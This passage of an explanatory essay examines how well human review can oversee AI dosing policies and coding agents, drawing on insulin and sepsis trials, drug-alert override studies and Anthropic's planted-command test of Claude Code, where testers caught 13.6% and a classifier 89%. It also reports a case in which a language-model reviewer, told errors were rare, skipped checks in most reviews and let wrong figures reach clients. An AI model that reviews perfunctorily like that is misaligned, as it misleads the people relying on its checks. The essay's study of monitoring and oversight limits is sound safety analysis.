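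Average error can also hide a single dangerous dose. A policy that matched the reference exactly for 23 hours and then gave 21.6 units too much in the next hour would have an average error of 0.9 units an hour, the same as GLUCOSE in the first database. The blind ratings would probably have exposed an overdose of that size, but they covered only 20 patients, so they provide little evidence about faults that affect one patient in a hundred. The ratings show how the experts judged GLUCOSE, but they don't measure how reliably the experts would notice a bad recommendation from it, because no one planted unsafe doses among the plans.

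The records suggest where to plant such doses. GLUCOSE's recommendations differed most from the treating doctors' doses when glucose was around 140 mg/dL, where doctors had given about six units on average and GLUCOSE recommended fewer than two. A reviewer used to giving six will often want to overrule the policy there, so a test should include both justified and unjustified low doses at that glucose level.

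### What 98.9% acceptance can mean

The highest acceptance rate comes from a randomised trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The trial assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals to five days of insulin dosing by either a system called iNCDSS or senior specialists. Doctors checked the system's doses for the next 24 hours on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%). Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the specialist group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0), which showed that the system was not worse by more than the preset limit of six points.

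iNCDSS does not appear to use reinforcement learning. The trial report refers to an earlier paper for its method, and there Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, trained several models on 38,406 recorded insulin doses. The best was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and learns here to predict the dose in the record. This is supervised learning, in which a program copies known answers, rather than a search for doses with better results. A review of trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, likewise describes iNCDSS as driven by machine learning and warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different techniques.

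The distinction helps explain the acceptance rate, because a model that predicts what doctors prescribe will mostly recommend what the doctor was about to prescribe anyway. In the earlier paper, the model's predictions were typically off by about 1.3 units, and doctors accepted 97.8% of its doses in 23 patients. Doctors would probably object more often to a reinforcement learning policy that departs from current practice. The trial's design also encouraged acceptance, because patients in the iNCDSS group were supposed to get the system's doses unless a doctor saw a reason to change them.

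Acceptance on its own is compatible with very different kinds of review. In each of these invented cases, doctors reject eight of 760 recommendations:

| | Unsafe recommendations | Unsafe ones rejected | Safe ones rejected | Unsafe doses given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, careful checking | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Good advice, hardly any checking | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Poor advice, weak checking | 40 | 8 | 0 | 32 |

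The rejection rate limits how high the hit rate can be. If 2% of the 760 recommendations (about 15) had been unsafe, doctors who rejected eight in total could have caught at most 53% of them. So when acceptance is this high, either unsafe advice is very rare or the reviewers are missing much of it.

The patient results in this trial suggest that the system's advice was good. Nobody in either group had a glucose level below 40 mg/dL, and both groups spent a similar amount of time at low levels. That is reassuring about common errors, but with only 75 patients in the iNCDSS group, the true rate of such severe episodes could still be as high as about 4%. The trial also took place on specialist wards and excluded patients with severe infections or serious heart, liver or kidney disease, whose insulin needs may be harder to predict. The ten doctors who filled in a questionnaire rated the system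 4.4 out of 5 for safety, but like the ratings of explanations in the sepsis studies, this is little evidence of how well they checked its recommendations.

A hospital whose logs show that doctors accept 98.9% of recommendations can test whether they are really checking them. In one case in ten, for example, it can have doctors enter their own dose before they see the recommendation. If the two doses are usually close, the doctors are mostly agreeing with the system independently. If the doses are often far apart and the doctors still accept, the recommendations are changing their minds, and the hospital should find out whether those changes are justified. It can also check whether rejections are concentrated where the risk is highest, such as among patients with failing kidneys, who clear insulin more slowly.

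Planted errors would provide the clearest evidence, but none of these three insulin projects used them. Suppose the doctors who accepted 98.9% of the system's doses also reviewed 40 dangerous doses mixed with several hundred ordinary ones in a simulator. If they stopped 38, the high acceptance rate on the ward would mostly reflect good advice, but if they stopped only ten, patients' safety would have depended on the algorithm.

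## How far human review can stretch

Once a hospital knows what share of unsafe recommendations its reviewers catch, it can work out how many cases they must check before a clean record means anything. If a share p of recommendations is unsafe, the chance that n independent ones include no unsafe one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean sample shows with 95% confidence that the true share is below p when this chance is at most 5%, which takes about

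n = 3 / p

reviews, or 3 / (p × H) if reviewers catch only a share H of the unsafe recommendations.

| Unsafe share to rule out | Clean reviews if reviewers catch everything | Clean reviews if they catch 83% | Hours for the 83% case, at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 360 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 | 1,200 |

Reviewers who caught every unsafe recommendation would therefore need 1,000 hours to show that fewer than one recommendation in 10,000 is unsafe. Reviewers who caught 83%, the share of unsafe doses that doctors stopped in the sepsis simulation, would need 1,200 hours.

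Even the figure of 36,000 cases is optimistic. If the reviewers find a single unsafe recommendation, the number required rises to about 57,000. Doctors in the simulation also stopped 29% of safe doses, so somebody would have to give a second opinion on more than 10,000 false alarms. The formula also treats every case as independent, but 30,000 four-hourly decisions could come from fewer than 1,700 patients. If unsafe advice tends to recur in the same patients, finding none in those decisions would show only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 560.

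*Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI model that drafts briefs, recommends the same rule of about 3/q clean audits before dropping human review, where q is the highest error rate acceptable without review. The model made no errors in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. But the briefs came from only 20 packets of documents, and if each packet counts as one observation, the upper limit is 14%.

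A program can check every recommendation against all four sepsis scenarios, so people can spend these hours looking for unsafe doses that no rule describes.

### Sampling where the hazards are

A hospital can reduce the number of reviews by checking only the patients for whom a mistake is most likely or most harmful. In the AI Clinician's safety data, the conditions that define the four scenarios, such as a pressure below 55, applied to about 16% of decision points (ignoring overlaps). If all unsafe recommendations occurred there, a rate of one in 10,000 overall would be about one in 1,600 within the scenarios. Ruling out a rate that high would take 5,800 reviews instead of 36,000.

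Targeted sampling also covers rare situations better. A random sample of 36,000 decisions would contain only about 24 patients in scenario C, which combines low blood pressure with low central venous pressure.

The saving depends on that condition being true, because the sample contains nothing from the other 84% of decisions. The woman recovering from heart surgery, for whom the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor, would probably not have been in the sample. The hospital can add 1,000 random cases from outside the scenarios, but even if all of them look fine, as many as 30 in 10,000 recommendations there could still be unsafe. The hospital could then claim "fewer than one in 10,000" only for the hazards the team had already thought of.

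### Hospital alerts and coding agents

These calculations also assume that reviewers check the last case as carefully as the first. Hospitals have long seen this assumption fail with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. Doctors can override a warning and keep the order. Because this software checks the doctor's decision, the worrying sign is frequent overrides, whereas with a dosing policy, whose recommendations a person checks, it is frequent acceptance.

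Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% interval 73.0–86.7%), according to a review of 44 studies by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software in two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders, and that staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

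The number of alerts seems to be part of the reason. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. At that rate, a doctor who accepts half of all first alerts would accept about 8% of sixth alerts. A British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift rated their own vigilance lower and overrode more alerts than nurses with fewer than ten.

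Programmers now face a similar stream of requests. Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI tool that can write and run software by itself, but it traditionally asked permission before each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users were approving 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the tool proposed before starting work. They may read a plan more carefully because it comes once and covers many steps, or they may disagree with plans more often than with single commands.

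### What the two rates leave out

A high override rate can be reasonable. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts in an emergency department, of which reviewers judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked alerts that doctors often dismissed, so the share among all alerts is probably higher. If 73 of 1,000 alerts mattered, a perfect doctor would override the other 927. A doctor who dismissed 927 at random would have the same override rate but miss about 68 of the 73.

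Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that experts who checked doctors' individual overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. All five studies that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue either. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. They point out that fatigue should lead doctors to override every type of alert at similar rates, but the rates sometimes differ. Doctors may instead misjudge one type because its warning is unclear, and showing fewer alerts would not fix that. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a sustained fall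 in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline.

The 97% approval rate has the same weakness, since most of the commands were probably safe. The rise from 93% could mean that users had become careless or that the tool had improved. To find out how well people check commands, Anthropic had a research firm plant one clearly dangerous command in the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

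Anthropic published this to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request more often, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, 13.6% is so far below the 83% in the sepsis simulation that a hospital should not assume its doctors would match that rate on a busy ward. Reviewers' confidence does not show whether they are catching faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

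### When review makes the average worse

Even attentive reviewers can make a good system's decisions worse by changing them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone. The combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down this result, showing a gain of 0.46 from combining them where people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better.

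The pattern has held for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 171 of the 2026 results allow the second comparison, and the experiments vary so much that the average predicts little about any one task. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task and when the AI gave explanations, but both findings are correlations across very different studies. In the sepsis experiment, explanations had no measurable effect on doses.

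Human review of a dosing policy can lower average performance and still be worthwhile, because it is meant to prevent rare disasters. At the sepsis simulation's rates, with 2% of recommendations unsafe, reviewers stop about 17 safe doses for every unsafe one. If the policy's safe doses are slightly better than what doctors give instead, review does more good than harm only if an unsafe dose is more than about 17 times as harmful as replacing a safe one. That is plausible for a norepinephrine overdose but less so for starting the drug slightly late.

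### Losing practice

Reviewers need a dose of their own in mind to compare with the recommendation, and they may get worse at choosing one if the system usually does it for them. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen, and researchers compared examinations done *without* the software in the three months before and after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the results:

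| | Before (795 examinations) | After (648 examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

The fall of six percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and other factors. But this was an observational study of 19 doctors, and the two groups of patients differed. It also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so a real decline within three months would look more like reduced attention than lost skill, and attention may be easier to restore.

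A Japanese study found no such decline over three years, according to the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The letter also highlights that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without the software as with it, and suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. If so, a hospital that measured skill only by the number of adenomas found would not detect this harm.

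The equivalent test for a dosing policy is to have doctors regularly choose doses without advice and check whether their choices drift from an expert panel's. The Polish study needed more than 1,400 examinations to detect a six-point change, so one hospital may take a long time to collect enough cases for a clear answer.

### Approving a system because someone will check it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. Requiring oversight then does harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected, and when the tool makes a mistake, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

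Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommended doses are unsafe, and a hospital approves the policy because it expects doctors to stop 83% of the unsafe ones, leaving about three. If the doctors catch only 13.6%, as the coding testers did, they will approve about 17 dangerous doses.

Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would get to review both.

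Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated systems' errors in several studies. They argue that oversight reduces risk when the person can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over their own actions (including the ability to stay attentive) and has the right intentions. A doctor on the fiftieth request of the night, for example, may struggle to stay attentive. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* likewise calls oversight a necessary safeguard that currently rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement. Verfassungsblog (2025) finds that European rules often risk creating only the appearance of oversight.

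The sepsis simulation supports Sterz and colleagues, because doctors who had time and only needed to find extreme errors caught most of them. But it doesn't address Green's complaint about institutions that never check whether such conditions hold. In practice, both positions lead to much the same advice, that a hospital should measure the share of errors reviewers catch under real conditions before relying on their review. Green's argument also implies that if the policy would be unacceptable without review, a disappointing result should stop the project.

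### Four ways to extend review

If people cannot check everything carefully, the hospital has to decide what they check.

| Method | What people see | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by uncertainty | Cases where the system is unsure | Errors made with confidence |
| Random audits | A sample of everything, usually afterwards | Most rare errors, and harm done before the audit |
| A screening model | Cases that a second model flags | Errors that both models share |
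| Automatic limits | Blocked doses that need a replacement | Harmful doses that break no rule, and wrong measurements |

One form of routing uses *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Sterz and colleagues describe a system that acts alone when the set has one member and asks a person when it has several. But the 95% is an average over all cases. If the system acts alone on 3,500 recommendations a day and 5% of those sets omit the right dose, 175 wrong doses a day go ahead without review. In sepsis nobody knows the right dose, so the method would have to treat the doses doctors gave as correct, and the guarantee would cover agreement with doctors, including their mistakes.

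Confidence can also come from very little evidence, as with the aggressive treatment that all six patients survived. A person should therefore also check doses that few similar patients have received.

How well a system's uncertainty matches its errors can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 5,000 recommendations a day, the difference is 480 reviews.

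Sending more cases to human reviewers can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who checks the first 50 cases perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to 20%. The reviewer missed 39% of the dangerous actions when all 125 cases were sent for review, but only 22% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw just the riskiest 72% of cases. Turan assumed this decline in reliability, so a hospital cannot use the simulation to find its own reviewers' limit. The cases were also unusually hard, and the automated screening could avoid missing any dangerous action only by sending nearly every case to the reviewer.

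Random audits don't rely on a theory about where the errors are, so they can reveal mistakes the policy made with high confidence and hazards that nobody listed. They are slow because most of an untargeted sample is uneventful.

A screening model can check every case and is not affected by fatigue. In Anthropic's test, its classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands. The results suggest that people would be a poor backup for the rest. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%) but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%), so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people too. Adding the testers' review would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

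Shared errors are a bigger risk when the screener and the policy learned from the same records. Doctors often left very low blood pressure untreated, so both models may treat this as normal. Suppose 30 of 100 unsafe recommendations leave very low blood pressure untreated, and the screener catches none of these but 90% of the others. It catches 63% overall, but a test with planted overdoses would give a rate near 90%. Buying the screener from another company may not solve this, since Vaccaro and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that models from different families may still make similar errors.

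Screening models can also check less thoroughly when told that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* used a language model as the reviewer and told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, when the true rate was 30%. The model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model looked something up in every review, and no wrong figures reached the client.

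People can compensate for a screener's blind spots by continuing to review some of what it passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food-aid payments. When people checked only what the AI flagged, the number of jurisdictions that met their error target rose from 17 to 21 as the AI's detection rate rose from 60% to 100%. When ordinary review continued as well, the number rose from 25 to 27 over the same range, so a low detection rate made less difference.

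Automatic limits, which work like the action filters described earlier, need little human attention unless they block actions often. Frequent blocks are a warning sign, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A hospital could similarly stop automatic dosing and call a doctor after several blocks for one patient.

### A plan for 5,000 recommendations a day

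Hourly dosing for 208 patients produces about 5,000 recommendations a day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 167 hours, or 21 people reviewing for full eight-hour shifts. A hospital could instead let the system make small, reversible changes by itself and divide the review as follows. The numbers are invented, and a real hospital would get its own from a silent run.

| Part of the review | Cases a day | Who checks them | Minutes |
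|---|---|---|---|
| Doses blocked by automatic limits | 50 | Bedside doctor, who chooses a replacement | 100 |
| Large or hard-to-reverse doses | 150 | Bedside doctor, before the dose | 300 |
| Unfamiliar patients and cases flagged by a screener | 100 | Bedside doctor, before the dose | 200 |
| Random audit of the other 4,700 | 60 | Another doctor, within a day | 120 |
| Extra audit in the hazard scenarios | 40 | Another doctor, within a day | 80 |
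| Planted unsafe doses | 10 | Whoever would normally review them | 20 |
| **Total** | **410** | | **820** |

This takes just under 14 hours a day. If each doctor covers 12 patients on a 12-hour shift, the 300 requests before treatment come to about nine per doctor per shift. That leaves time to read each one, although no study has established a safe number.

The planted doses measure the hit rate to within about five percentage points every three weeks, and the software intercepts any planted dose that a reviewer accepts. The auditors enter their own dose before they see the system's, which also keeps them in practice.

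At 60 random audits a day and a hit rate of 83%, two months without finding an unsafe recommendation would show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the unreviewed recommendations is unsafe. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 is unsafe would take about 20 months. By then the developers may have retrained the policy, and the count would have to start again. A hospital that needs the stricter figure before launch has to complete the reviews during the silent run, for example by doing 1,000 a day for 36 days.

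The plan also needs a rule for days when requests pile up, since a broken sensor could triple the number of flags overnight. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once reviewers persistently get more requests than they can handle, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before any particular failure. If doctors get more than, say, 15 requests in a shift, the hospital should return some patients to ordinary care, with doctors setting their doses, instead of expecting faster reviews. After one confirmed dangerous dose, the hospital should suspend automatic dosing for similar patients until the team has searched the logs for other dangerous doses.

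The automatic limit and the doctor's review catch different faults. If the policy recommends a high dose of norepinephrine at a blood pressure of 110, the automatic limit blocks it. If the policy confidently recommends 848 mL of fluid for someone recovering from heart surgery, the dose is large enough to need a doctor's approval.

But suppose the policy, with high confidence, gives such patients 200 mL too much in one of every 1,000 unreviewed recommendations. No limit, screener or uncertainty estimate detects the error. The random audit would find the first case after about 20 days on average, and by then roughly 94 patients would have received the extra fluid. Doubling the audit to 120 cases would halve the delay and add two hours of review a day.

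A wrong measurement is even harder to catch. If a faulty sensor reports a pressure of 75 when the real one is 54, the policy, the limits and the screener all use the wrong number, and so does an auditor who reads the chart. A nurse should therefore take a new reading by hand when the recommendation appears, for ten of each day's audits. If one reading in 100 is wrong, these checks would find the first error after about ten days.
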